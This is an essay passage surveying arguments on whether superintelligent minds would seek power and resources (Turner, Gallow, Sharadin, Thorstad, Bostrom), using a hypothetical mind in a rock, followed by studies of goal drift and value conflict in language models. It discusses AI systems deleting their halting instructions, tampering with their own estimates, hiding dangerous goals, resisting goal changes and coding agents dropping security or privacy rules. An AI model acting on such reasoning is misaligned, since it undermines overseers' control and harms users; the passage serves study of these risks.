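*Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is the leading attempt to establish what most goals favour. It inspired several later theorems, including the one by Krakovna and Kramar about shutdown, and Thorstad explains it in detail. In its model, an agent moves between states, collects a reward in each, and may give less weight to later rewards than earlier ones.

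In a simple case, the agent can go left, where it will have a choice of three final outcomes, or right, where there is only one. It then stays in the outcome it reaches. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes, one to each. The highest reward is on the right in 6 of these and on the left in 18, so the agent should go left in three quarters of them.

Any four different numbers would give the same result. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for much more complicated networks of states. Their result requires the larger side to contain a copy of the smaller one, meaning that the states can be relabelled so that everything the agent could do on the smaller side matches something it could do on the larger. If so, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger side as favour the smaller.

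They also define the power of a state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor for each step of delay, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. In the simple case, the formula reduces to the average reward of the best outcome within reach. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes has an average reward of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a single outcome.

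Extra matter usually adds options. A mind with two kilograms of rock can use both, or use one and ignore the other. But the theorems are about options, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The requirement about copies can also fail. If getting the second kilogram means quarrying a hillside, the mind loses every outcome in which the hillside stays as it was.

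Power in this sense also needn't harm anyone. Thorstad points out that an agent could use it to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Gallow adds that if "power" just means being able to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligences to collect them.

### What the symmetry assumption does

The count gives a probability only if all the rearrangements are equally likely. Suppose an observer studies how engineers trained an agent and is 90% sure that its favourite outcome is the one on the right. Rearranging this belief produces four versions, one for each outcome that could be the likely favourite, and in three of them the likely favourite is on the left. The theorem still holds, but the observer should expect the agent to go right.

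Thorstad objects here, as he does to Krakovna and Kramar's result, that we can infer little about what an agent has learned to want from the number of conceivable alternatives. If he could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, three quarters of the possible rearrangements of his values would make a crime his first choice, but that doesn't mean he obeys the law only by luck.

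Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Turner and colleagues usually treat shutdown as a single state, so any larger set of states outnumbers it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might only count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and engineers could make agents safe just by telling them about it. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent wants.

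The same problem affects counts of what an agent could do with more matter. A second kilogram of rock adds an astronomical number of possible arrangements of atoms, but most of them are equally worthless to a mind that wants digits of pi. That mind wants the rock because digits take up space. The resource argument needs no counting for a known goal such as D. Counting matters when the goal is unknown, but then nobody can say which rearrangements are likely.

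Thorstad's objections remove the support for a figure such as three in four but don't supply another. The true figure is much lower if training reliably gives agents decent values, and it could be higher if training tends to produce open-ended goals.

### Random desires

Gallow also reasons about randomly chosen desires, but reaches a very different result. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and gives a random score to each complete way the world could go. The scores are independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict another. Each way the world could go includes Sia's actions as well as their results, so she might care about whether she spent the afternoon mining, and not only about what she mined.

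In a single choice between two plans with different expected consequences, such as gathering matter and carrying on with her calculations, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow proves that, with three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being her favourite, so none can have more than a 50% chance.

He does find three biases, one of which is towards options that leave less to chance. He measures this by squaring the probability of each outcome of an option, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An option with a certain outcome gets 1, and a toss of a fair coin gets about 0.71. If the random scores follow a bell curve, Sia is more likely to choose options with a higher figure, because a gamble's score is an average of several scores, and averages are less often extreme. Given one certain option and two coin tosses, Sia picks the certain option about 37% of the time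 and each coin toss about 32%. This bias may make Sia less likely to gather resources or develop new technology, since the results of both are hard to predict.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. Suppose she will have to choose between a and b, and could first adopt new desires that would make her choose a. If she keeps her present desires, she can still choose whichever she likes better. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible futures, one where she chooses a and one where she chooses b. If the scores of all three futures come from the same distribution, the best future is one in which she keeps her desires in two cases out of three.

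Sia's last bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. In Gallow's example, she can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose a different prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes in all, today's is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times out of ten.

This resembles Turner's result, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either stop now, safely, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only playing leads to further choices, so, other things being equal, a Sia with random desires will probably play. Gallow also finds no general bias towards gathering resources. Even removing humans from the world might leave Sia with fewer choices, since other agents tend to create choices for her.

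### Did Gallow leave out the important actions?

Critics reply that Gallow's examples include nothing like building a better tool, which an agent does to put itself in a stronger position later. His result about even odds compares complete plans, whereas the resource argument is about how plans begin. Suppose a mind can reach one outcome with the matter it has and nine others only by gathering more. If its goal is random, any two outcomes are equally likely to be the better of the pair, but for nine goals in ten the best plan starts with gathering matter.

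The critics are right that a superintelligence could be equally likely to choose any complete plan and still have a strong tendency to start by gathering resources. Gallow can accept this, because his example of the ten prizes works the same way. It is still disputed whether gathering matter opens up so many more outcomes, and whether the bias towards predictable plans would cancel the effect. His theorems don't show which bias is stronger.

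Gallow's assumption that the scores are independent is harder to defend. Goal D gives the same score to any two futures that contain the same number of digits. Under Gallow's assumptions, the chance that two futures get exactly the same score is zero, so a mind with goal D, T or R could never come up. A Sia under these assumptions may love one future and hate another that differs from it only in the position of a pebble. Goals that people can describe ignore most details of the world. If a mind cares only about the quantity of something that takes matter or energy to produce, the odds that it will want more matter or energy are probably much better than even.

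Gallow chose his distribution because, if intelligence can be combined with any goal, there seems to be no reason to favour some desires over others. He concludes that predictions about a superintelligence require empirical work on the desires AI systems are likely to have. The objection about independence supports that conclusion, since it shows how much the answer depends on the starting distribution.

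### More than none, or more than enough?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks the resource argument is unclear about what it means to "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing further. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal. But if the baseline is his probability of success when he does nothing, then doing nothing can't raise that probability, and so wouldn't count as promoting his goal.

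Sharadin finds similar problems with other standards of comparison and concludes that promotion always involves a contrast. Doing A *rather than B* promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given A than given B. The claim that gathering extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete, and he considers two ways to finish it:

- Gathering extreme amounts *rather than none* promotes almost any goal. This is plausible, but it predicts dangerous behaviour only if those are the agent's only two options.
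- Gathering extreme amounts *rather than moderate amounts* promotes almost any goal. This would be alarming, but Sharadin says it is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is just as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

He compares the argument to a warning about a man called Brett. Whatever Brett's goal is, he is almost always more likely to achieve it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. That is true, but it's a reason to avoid Brett only if he has nothing else to eat.

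In the energy example, the mind with goal T and 50 units is like the customer with $1, at least if it is sure that its digits are correct. A mind can never complete goal D, so the probability of success is the wrong measure for that goal. Expected utility works better, and by that standard 26 trillion digits are better than 1.25 trillion, and more energy is always better than less. Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world fit it more closely, so that counting 99% of the sand on a beach is nearly as good as counting all of it. He argues that the general argument fails on this view too.

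His objection works well against the claim that almost *every* goal calls for extreme amounts of resources, which is how he reads Bostrom. It is weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares, whose superintelligence can have thousands of goals like buying gum and still want the stars because of a single goal like D.

### How much it would give up to get more

A superintelligence could always want more matter and energy without being willing to take a large risk to get them. Suppose two superintelligences could split the matter within their reach, or one of them could fight for all of it. The whole supply is enough for 10³⁰ digits of pi, the loser of a fight gets nothing, and we ignore any damage from the fight. If a mind with goal D values every digit equally, it should fight whenever its chance of winning is above one half. If it instead values the base-10 logarithm of its total, which is roughly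 the number of zeros, then getting everything scores 30 and getting half scores about 29.7, so it should fight only if its chance of winning is above about 99%. Both minds would rather have everything, as Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but only the one that values every digit equally would fight for it at nearly even odds.

The same difference affects whether a mind's other goals would hold it back. Thorstad says that a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from what people would want, but it doesn't threaten humanity. A catastrophe requires more extreme misalignment. The system might hardly care whether humans lose control of their future, or it might value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss. He calls the second possibility "rapid swamping".

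Rapid swamping would happen easily with goal D. Suppose the mind counts the disempowerment of humanity as a loss of 10²⁰ digits. A single kilogram of rock has room for tens of thousands of times that many. If the mind values every digit equally, the penalty no longer deters it once disempowering humanity would gain it more than 10²⁰ digits. If it instead scores its total by the number of zeros, the 10³⁰ digits within its reach would score only 30, so a penalty of 50 would outweigh anything it could gain.

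Thorstad doubts that training would produce such lopsided values. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad thinks this is a risk mainly for systems that need their goals written as simple formulas. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligence with that goal, it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons.

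Its answer is evidence that language models understand unstated limits on instructions, but much weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do given the opportunity. A system can know that people object to something without giving that any weight, and Thorstad himself notes that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

Other agents can also reduce what the mind gains by taking resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that their agent will trade with others only while trade brings in more than taking what they have. Suppose the mind could gain a net 600 units by trading with the owners of the region in the energy example. Seizing the region would gain it 990, minus whatever damage the owners did in return. The mind trades if it expects to lose 500 units in the fight, but attacks if it grows stronger and expects to lose only 50.

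Even without opposition, the resources needed to expand would limit how far a mind with goal D could expand at any given time. Suppose every region yields 1,000 units, but each is harder to reach than the last, so the first takes 10 units to harvest, the second 20, the third 40, and so on. The seventh takes 640 and is still worth harvesting. The eighth would take 1,280, more than it yields, so the mind would stop at seven until it found a way to harvest the eighth for less than 1,000.

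## When a mind would have reason to remain a rock

A mind in a rock would have reason to remain there only if it expected staying to serve its goal better than leaving or adding to itself. If it wanted nothing from anywhere else, it could also stay without a reason, as an ordinary stone does.

A mind could have reason to remain a rock if someone made it a good enough offer. Suppose the geologist promises a mind with goal D that she will keep a thousand other computers working on pi for as long as it stays in its rock. If it believes her and couldn't get as many digits by leaving, it should stay. Bostrom includes binding commitments among the reasons a superintelligence without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. In his account, it might also have no use for the technology, decide that it would take too many resources, have a final goal that rules it out, or fear that it would threaten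 its own stability. But the geologist's offer would give a mind in a laptop the same reason to stay there, so the reason doesn't depend on the mind being a rock.

### A goal that can be finished

A sea squirt starts life as a larva that swims about until it finds a suitable rock. It then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain, because it has less need for complicated thinking. Bostrom uses it to show that an agent may prefer less intelligence when intelligence costs more than it brings in. (He adds that academics sometimes notice something similar in colleagues who get tenure.)

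A mind with goal T might do the same once it had its trillion digits, but it can never be completely certain that all of them are right. Bostrom's agent that wants 32 paperclips has the same problem. After making them, it could use spare resources to test repeatedly whether there really are 32 and whether they meet the specifications. Each round of tests achieves less than the one before, but if testing has no downside for the agent, it is always better than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter in Bostrom's later book, lists this as one way an apparently self-limiting goal could lead an AI to turn most resources into infrastructure.

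To see when the testing would end, suppose the mind values a correct set of digits at 1 and a faulty set at 0. When it finishes, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error somewhere, and each full check cuts the remaining chance to a tenth. The nth check is then worth

0.9 × 10^−(n + 2)

The first check is worth 0.0009, the second is worth 0.00009, and each later check is worth a tenth of the one before. Every check is worth more than zero, so a mind that gives up nothing by checking never stops.

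Now suppose each check uses up 0.000001 of the value of the whole job. The third check is worth 0.000009, so the mind makes it. The fourth would be worth 0.0000009, less than it uses up, so the mind stops at three. Even if each check used up a billionth of that amount, the mind would still stop after 12.

Goal T, as stated, doesn't penalize effort, so the mind would need some other reason to stop checking. People stop checking that they locked the front door because they also want to get to work, and a mind with other goals would have similar reasons to stop. Checking could also be risky. If each check had a one in a billion chance of ruining the digits for good, the mind would stop after six checks, although it might first look for more matter to store backups in. The designers could also add a small penalty for using energy. The penalty would have to cover all the energy used on the mind's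 behalf, because otherwise the mind could build a machine outside the rock to do the checking.

A deadline would also work. If the goal is to have the digits by noon on Friday, nothing the mind does after noon can affect whether it succeeds, though it might gather a lot of extra machinery that morning.

It is harder to stop the mind by telling it to halt once it is 99.9999% sure of success. If its goal is still to make success as likely as possible, and it can edit its own program, it has a reason to delete that instruction. If its goal is instead to *be* 99.9999% sure, it could tamper with its own estimate, which is a form of reward hacking.

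If using energy were penalized, a mind with goal T would do best to shut itself down, rather than just stop checking, because all thinking uses energy. That would leave an ordinary stone with a trillion digits stored in it and no mind. T can therefore give a mind a reason to stop, but not to go on existing as a rock.

### Wanting to stay as it is

Goal R gives a mind the most direct reason to preserve its rock, but as in the earlier energy example, the mind may still strip the surrounding land to maintain a guard. Bostrom argues that if expansion took few resources, a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could keep gathering resources indefinitely to defend that planet, even with steeply declining returns.

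For goal R, the returns might not decline at all. If the rock has a 1% chance of destruction each year, it lasts 100 years on average. Suppose each new wall around it halves the risk. The average rises to 200 years with one wall, 400 with two, and 102,400 with ten. A mind that values every year equally would gain 512 times as much from the tenth wall as from the first. Real walls wouldn't keep halving the risk forever, but a mind with goal R could still have reason to build many of them around a rock that never moves.

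A mind whose final wish was to *be* a rock would refuse to move into a computer, however fast, but it might be willing to grow, because mountains and asteroids are also made of rock. If it wanted to remain exactly one kilogram, it couldn't grow, but it could still build guards as long as they didn't count as part of itself. Only a mind that also wanted to leave its surroundings alone would behave much like an ordinary stone.

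The orthogonality thesis allows for all of these wishes, but instrumental reasoning is unlikely to produce them, because a mind that can move or copy itself seldom needs one particular body. Somebody would have to give the mind an attachment to a particular body, or the attachment would have to develop in training.

### What "this rock" refers to

Even a mind that wanted to keep its rock might have trouble deciding what that meant, because "rock" is an everyday term and a superintelligence might come to describe the world quite differently. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. In one of his examples, an agent that has learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms.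 If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it may no longer know which states of the world satisfy its goal.

He works through a simple case in which an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

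De Blanc's method translates each square in the new model into squares in the old one, and translates back. If the translations are good, either model can stand in for the other. When the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the result of a step there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same answer as from the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations. De Blanc's program started with random translations and adjusted them to reduce the mismatch as far as it could.

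In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one. The new second and fourth squares matched the old second and third, and the new middle square was split about evenly between those two. The agent should therefore stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted to stand on the second of the four old squares, the translation would have blurred its goal by also giving the middle of the five new squares a score of about one half.

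"Keep this very rock as it is" has at least three translations into a model made of atoms:

- Every atom has to stay exactly where it is. Atoms vibrate, so the goal fails immediately, and the mind makes matters worse by thinking. It might try to cool the rock to near absolute zero and switch itself off.
- The same atoms have to stay in roughly the same arrangement. The mind can think, but it has to retrieve every grain that wears off.
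- There has to be a solid with the same shape, weight and appearance. The mind can then replace its granite, grain by grain, with something that computes faster.

De Blanc's method would probably favour the last translation, because it matches states by what they lead to and what the agent's sensors detect in them. He calls the method ad hoc and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. It works only for models with a limited number of states and is impractical for large ones, such as a model of every atom in a stone with 10²⁵ atoms.

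Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the possible readings stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent could manipulate its readings. A mind whose goal was to keep seeing the rock through its camera could put a photograph of it in front of the lens and grind up the rock itself.

### Staying small

A mind with no attachment to its form could still have physical reasons to stay small. Light takes about 0.3 nanoseconds to cross a stone 10 centimetres wide, and about half a second to cross a computer the size of Jupiter. If each bit can change 10¹⁵ times a second, as in Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter, it can change about 300,000 times while a signal crosses the stone, and nearly 500 trillion times while one crosses the Jupiter-sized computer. Information from the far side of the larger computer would therefore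 be badly out of date when it arrived.

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a message would take 326 million years to cross a civilisation spread across a supercluster of galaxies. They point out that this delay matters less for goals that can be pursued separately in each place than for goals that require the whole civilisation to be up to date before each step. Much of the arithmetic for pi can be divided among machines, so a mind with goal D could tolerate long delays better than a mind that needed one tightly connected train of thought.

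Signal delays are a reason to keep each thinking part small, but a mind with goal D could have a billion small parts. Signal delays also don't favour stone, since a chip of the same size has the same advantage. A kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit, the fastest speed physics allows, would be far too hot to be solid.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A mind might also stay quietly where it is because computing will take less energy later. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, falls with temperature, so a joule can erase more bits in colder surroundings. The background radiation in space is at about 3 kelvin and cools as the universe expands. A joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²² bits at 3 kelvin, and about 10³¹ at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, the temperature Sandberg and colleagues expect in around 270 billion years.

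According to the aestivation hypothesis, named after the word for sleeping through a hot summer, advanced alien civilisations may be invisible to us because they are waiting for the universe to cool. The wait would end after about 1.4 trillion years, when the temperature stops falling and a joule would support roughly 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does today. If the universe kept cooling forever, it might always seem better to wait a little longer. The wait needn't feel long, since a mind that runs as software could pause until it was over.

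However, the mind has to survive the wait. Waiting 270 billion years would multiply its digits by about 300 million. If it values every digit equally, waiting is better than using all its energy now only if its yearly risk of destruction is below about 1 in 14 billion. An unguarded stone is unlikely to be that safe. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect a civilisation to expand first, to secure raw materials, before settling down. They accept that civilisations with limited goals might be content to wait at home, but consider this risky because others may be expanding.

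Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the case for waiting wrongly assumes that the disorder from erased bits has to go into the background radiation. That disorder can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and today's universe is full of such things.

For example, if one stone is at 400 kelvin and another is at 100 kelvin, heat flowing from the hot stone to the cold one can drive an engine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the cold stone. If each stone weighs one kilogram and needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, then under ideal conditions the engine can erase about 5 × 10²⁵ bits before both stones reach 250 kelvin. The temperature of space doesn't affect this number, so waiting for space to cool wouldn't increase it.

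Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation could have reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference. The cooling of space gives it an extra reason to seize matter, including cold and inert matter, because it could use that matter to build insulated containers, trap some background radiation inside and put disorder there without giving up the benefits of waiting. They caution that a more realistic model of the far future might undermine both sides' arguments.

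One possible exception is a mind that can never reach anything except its own rock. It already controls all the matter it can reach, and once the whole rock is at the same temperature, the main thing left to exploit is the temperature difference between the rock and the sky. By the formula in Bennett and colleagues' paper, a rock at 300 kelvin with the heat capacity used above could power about 10²⁸ erasures under today's sky, and about ten times as many once the sky had cooled to 0.3 kelvin. The mind would therefore have some reason to wait, but the rock would have to retain its heat for roughly 30 billion years. A bare rock of that size in deep space would fall to half its temperature in less than a day, so the mind would need to be inside something more like a vacuum flask.

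An impatient mind has less reason to wait, but it may also have less reason to expand. Suppose a space probe uses resources that could have produced 1 unit of digits, and brings back enough to produce 10 units after 200 years. A mind that halves the value of digits for every century of delay values the return at 2.5 units and sends the probe. A mind that halves it for every decade values the return at about 0.00001 units and does not. Even the second mind would take nearby matter if doing so produced a net gain in digits within a year or two.

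So neither paper gives a mind with goal D much reason to stay in a single rock. Both accounts imply that it should gather matter, but they differ on whether it should then wait (Sandberg and colleagues) or start using the matter (Bennett and colleagues).

### Seeing no point in going on

A superintelligence might not care enough to do any of this. In MIT Technology Review's *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden imagines an advanced but poorly motivated intelligence that calculates the Sun will burn out in a few billion years and decides to play video games until then. He finds this as plausible as the ambitious machines of science fiction, and compares it to Marvin, the brilliant robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, who mostly sits around and complains. He suggests that aliens may also have decided to stay at home and watch TV, which might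 explain why we haven't met any.

Boyden is responding to the idea of a singularity, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He points out that repeating a process doesn't always lead to runaway growth. If you keep pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians, the display settles at about 0.739, a fixed point that further presses don't change. Similarly, if each machine built a successor twice as intelligent but half as motivated, the tenth successor would be about a thousand times as intelligent as the original and a thousandth as motivated. Eventually, one of the machines would be too unmotivated to build the next. Boyden therefore thinks designers need to build in "motivation amplification", so that the desire to continue grows along with intelligence.

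This is a reasonable warning about design, but it doesn't show that intelligence makes goals seem pointless. A mind needs a goal before the Sun's death can count for or against anything. A mind with goal D values digits, and the digits it calculates in the next billion years still count if the Sun later burns out. If anything, the Sun's death gives it a reason to find another source of energy. It would have reason to despair only if its goal required the digits to last forever. On the Humean view that Bostrom uses to separate moral beliefs from motives, believing that everything ends doesn't by itself remove a desire. Even the mind that plays video games wants to play them, and it might want a faster computer for that.

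Boyden's prediction fits a mind whose motivation, like a person's, depends on mood or on hope of a lasting result. Such a mind could lose interest and stay in its rock, but it would have no more reason to stay than to leave, and it wouldn't necessarily stop someone from smashing the rock.

Others expect a sufficiently powerful mind to find endless things to do. The science writer John Horgan describes several of these ideas in Scientific American's *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*. The physicist Freeman Dyson guessed that a mind filling the universe would be a scientist, and that its search for knowledge would never end. He based this partly on Gödel's theorem, which implies that no given set of axioms can answer every mathematical question. The novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined an artist that creates whole universes. Dyson's answer works only for a mind that wants knowledge. A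 mind with goal D doesn't need that answer, because the decimals of pi never run out.

### Intelligence without goals of its own

The minds discussed so far all had goals, even if some had finished or abandoned them. An intelligent system that never had goals of its own might be the most rock-like. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability.

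If such a system ran in the rock, the geologist could ask it how likely it was that a better computer would produce more digits. The system might answer 99.9% and then take no action. It could describe in detail how to escape from a rock and predict what a mind with goal D would do there, without any inclination to leave.

Bengio and colleagues worry that a system like this could still acquire hidden goals or influence events through its predictions. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win an election might help the candidate win. They propose two safeguards but don't test them. The first is to ask the system about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no effect on anything. The second is a training objective that has a single best solution and doesn't depend on interaction with the real world, so that more computing power brings the system closer to the correct probabilities.

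Eric Drexler, an engineer who has long argued against picturing advanced AI as a single powerful agent, claims that AI systems lack drives of their own by default. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025), he attributes this to how they are selected. Evolution kept organisms that survived and reproduced, so everything in an animal's mind developed to keep it alive. AI developers keep whatever performs tasks well, and they don't measure a system's own survival. He compares this to breeding dogs and cattle for traits people want, often at the expense of their ability to survive in the wild.

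He also notes that the instrumental convergence thesis applies only to systems that act on final goals. A system that merely reasons about such goals has no instrumental reason to protect itself or gather matter. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who cites Drexler in *What Does AI Want?*, writes that if nobody asks today's systems anything, they will "just sit there impassively until the end of time".

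But people who build useful systems tend to give them goals. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it how to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. If the geologist asks how to get as many digits of pi as possible and follows every instruction, she and the rock together behave like an agent with goal D. By following the instructions, she may soon provide the rock with a second computer, a power station and a mining company, even though the rock itself hasn't moved.

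They also expect competition between companies and between countries to favour systems that act more independently. Having a person approve every step slows the work down, and nobody can plan a difficult project completely in advance, because each step depends on how the earlier ones went. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* similarly finds that advanced AI needn't be agentic by default, as Drexler's earlier model of AI as a collection of services shows, but that there may be pressures towards agency.

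Drexler accepts that goal-directed behaviour can arise from trial-and-error training, imitating people, the way engineers put a system together and economic pressure. He thinks these risks depend on particular choices, so people can avoid them. For large projects, he recommends dividing the work among separate systems that propose plans, evaluate them, carry out limited tasks and monitor the results, while people make the decisions.

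Drexler is probably right that a highly intelligent system could lack goals of its own. But people probably wouldn't leave it without any, because a machine that can finish a long job by itself is commercially valuable. A superintelligence with no goals would stay in its rock as long as nobody gave it a goal, but it would have no reason of its own to stay.

| Possible reason to remain | Goal D | Goal T | Goal R |
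|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a good offer | Holds if staying brings more digits | Holds only if it helps the mind finish | Holds if it makes the rock safer |
| The goal is finished | Fails, because there is always another digit | Removes any reason to leave once further checking costs more than it is worth | Fails, because every further year counts |
| The mind wants to keep this rock | Fails | Fails | Holds, but allows outside guards and depends on what "this rock" means |
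| Signals cross a small body faster | Favours small parts, in any material and any number | Favours a small, fast computer | Irrelevant to keeping the rock |
| Computing gets cheaper later | Favours delay in some cases, usually after gathering matter | Fails if the mind can finish now | Fails, because the rock needs guarding now |
| Everything ends eventually | Fails unless the digits must last forever | Fails, because the mind can finish first | Fails, because the years before the end still count |
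| The system has no goals of its own | Doesn't apply to a mind that pursues D | Doesn't apply to a mind that pursues T | Doesn't apply to a mind that pursues R |

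## What present AI systems show

Nobody has a superintelligence to test, but researchers can give a language model a goal and see whether the model keeps to it. A model can get goals in two ways. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and may leave it with lasting preferences. The people who use the model can also give it a goal in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the text it reads.

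### Keeping a goal through long work

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four language models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. For example, they instructed a model in its system prompt to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. They then showed it news articles and emails from unhappy stakeholders with arguments for higher profits, but none of these contained an order to change its goal.

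Goal drift is the tendency to move away from the original goal. A model's drift score was the drop, under pressure, in the share of its budget that it put into companies that fit its goal. If a model put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60% with it, its score was 0.2. All four models drifted. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply told them to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it simply told them to minimise emissions. The scores fell significantly when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal", so some of the drift may have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a human fund manager would also pay attention to emails from stakeholders.

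In a harder test, the model had to make money first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. This tested for an early form of what Arike and colleagues call intrinsification, in which an instrumental goal becomes permanent. (This would happen to a mind with goal D if it guarded its power supply for so long that it stopped working on pi.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet directed its new investments correctly in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of making money. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. The models were more likely to keep shares they should have sold than to buy the wrong new ones.

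To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making rounds with one long message repeating a single piece of text. This caused little drift, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main problem. When they instead replaced the model's earlier replies with random sentences, drift increased with the number of replies. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

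*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same simulation. Over 30 rounds of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but every newer model kept to its goal apart from minor fluctuations.

The newer models were less reliable when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Models that reason before they answer drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. In the longest test of switching goals, only GPT-5.1 did so. Several of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares.

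Most models recovered much better when ranking patients in a simulated emergency room, so inherited drift depends on the kind of work. It still matters for a mind that hands its work to a successor, because a record of the earlier work could make the successor drift even if its program is sound.

Menon and colleagues also changed the system prompt halfway through, from maximising profits to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, which could reflect goal preservation or a failure to detect the change. The version of Claude that reasons before responding was good at switching to the new goal. If Claude had been protecting the profit goal, more reasoning should have helped it do so. Its more stable goal may have been to follow its current instructions.

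### When instructions conflict with training

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a system prompt conflicts with values the model probably learned in training. They gave three coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule that favoured one value over another. Comments in the code argued for breaking the rule.

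In one experiment, GPT-5 mini was given a rule to make a payment service faster by skipping a repeated security check, along with comments in favour of security. It followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it broke the rule in every run. A second AI model judged these violations deliberate. GPT-5 mini drifted from the rule far less when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed.

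Unlike the agents that leaned towards safety, Grok Code Fast 1 dropped a rule that protected users' privacy when given comments that the full data would be more useful. The programs were small, and Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the rules were somewhat contrived.

A model can drift from an instruction because it has a stronger goal from training. Arike and colleagues found that pressure on models to depart from their instructions worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. If engineers trained a mind to care about security but only instructed it to calculate pi, its behaviour over a long period might depend more on the training than on the instruction.

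### Would a model rather keep its values?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function that fitted each model's choices. Because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is then

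P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into about 84%. Utility functions fitted the larger models better. The largest also had few circular preferences, like those of the traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago. Fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes were circular.

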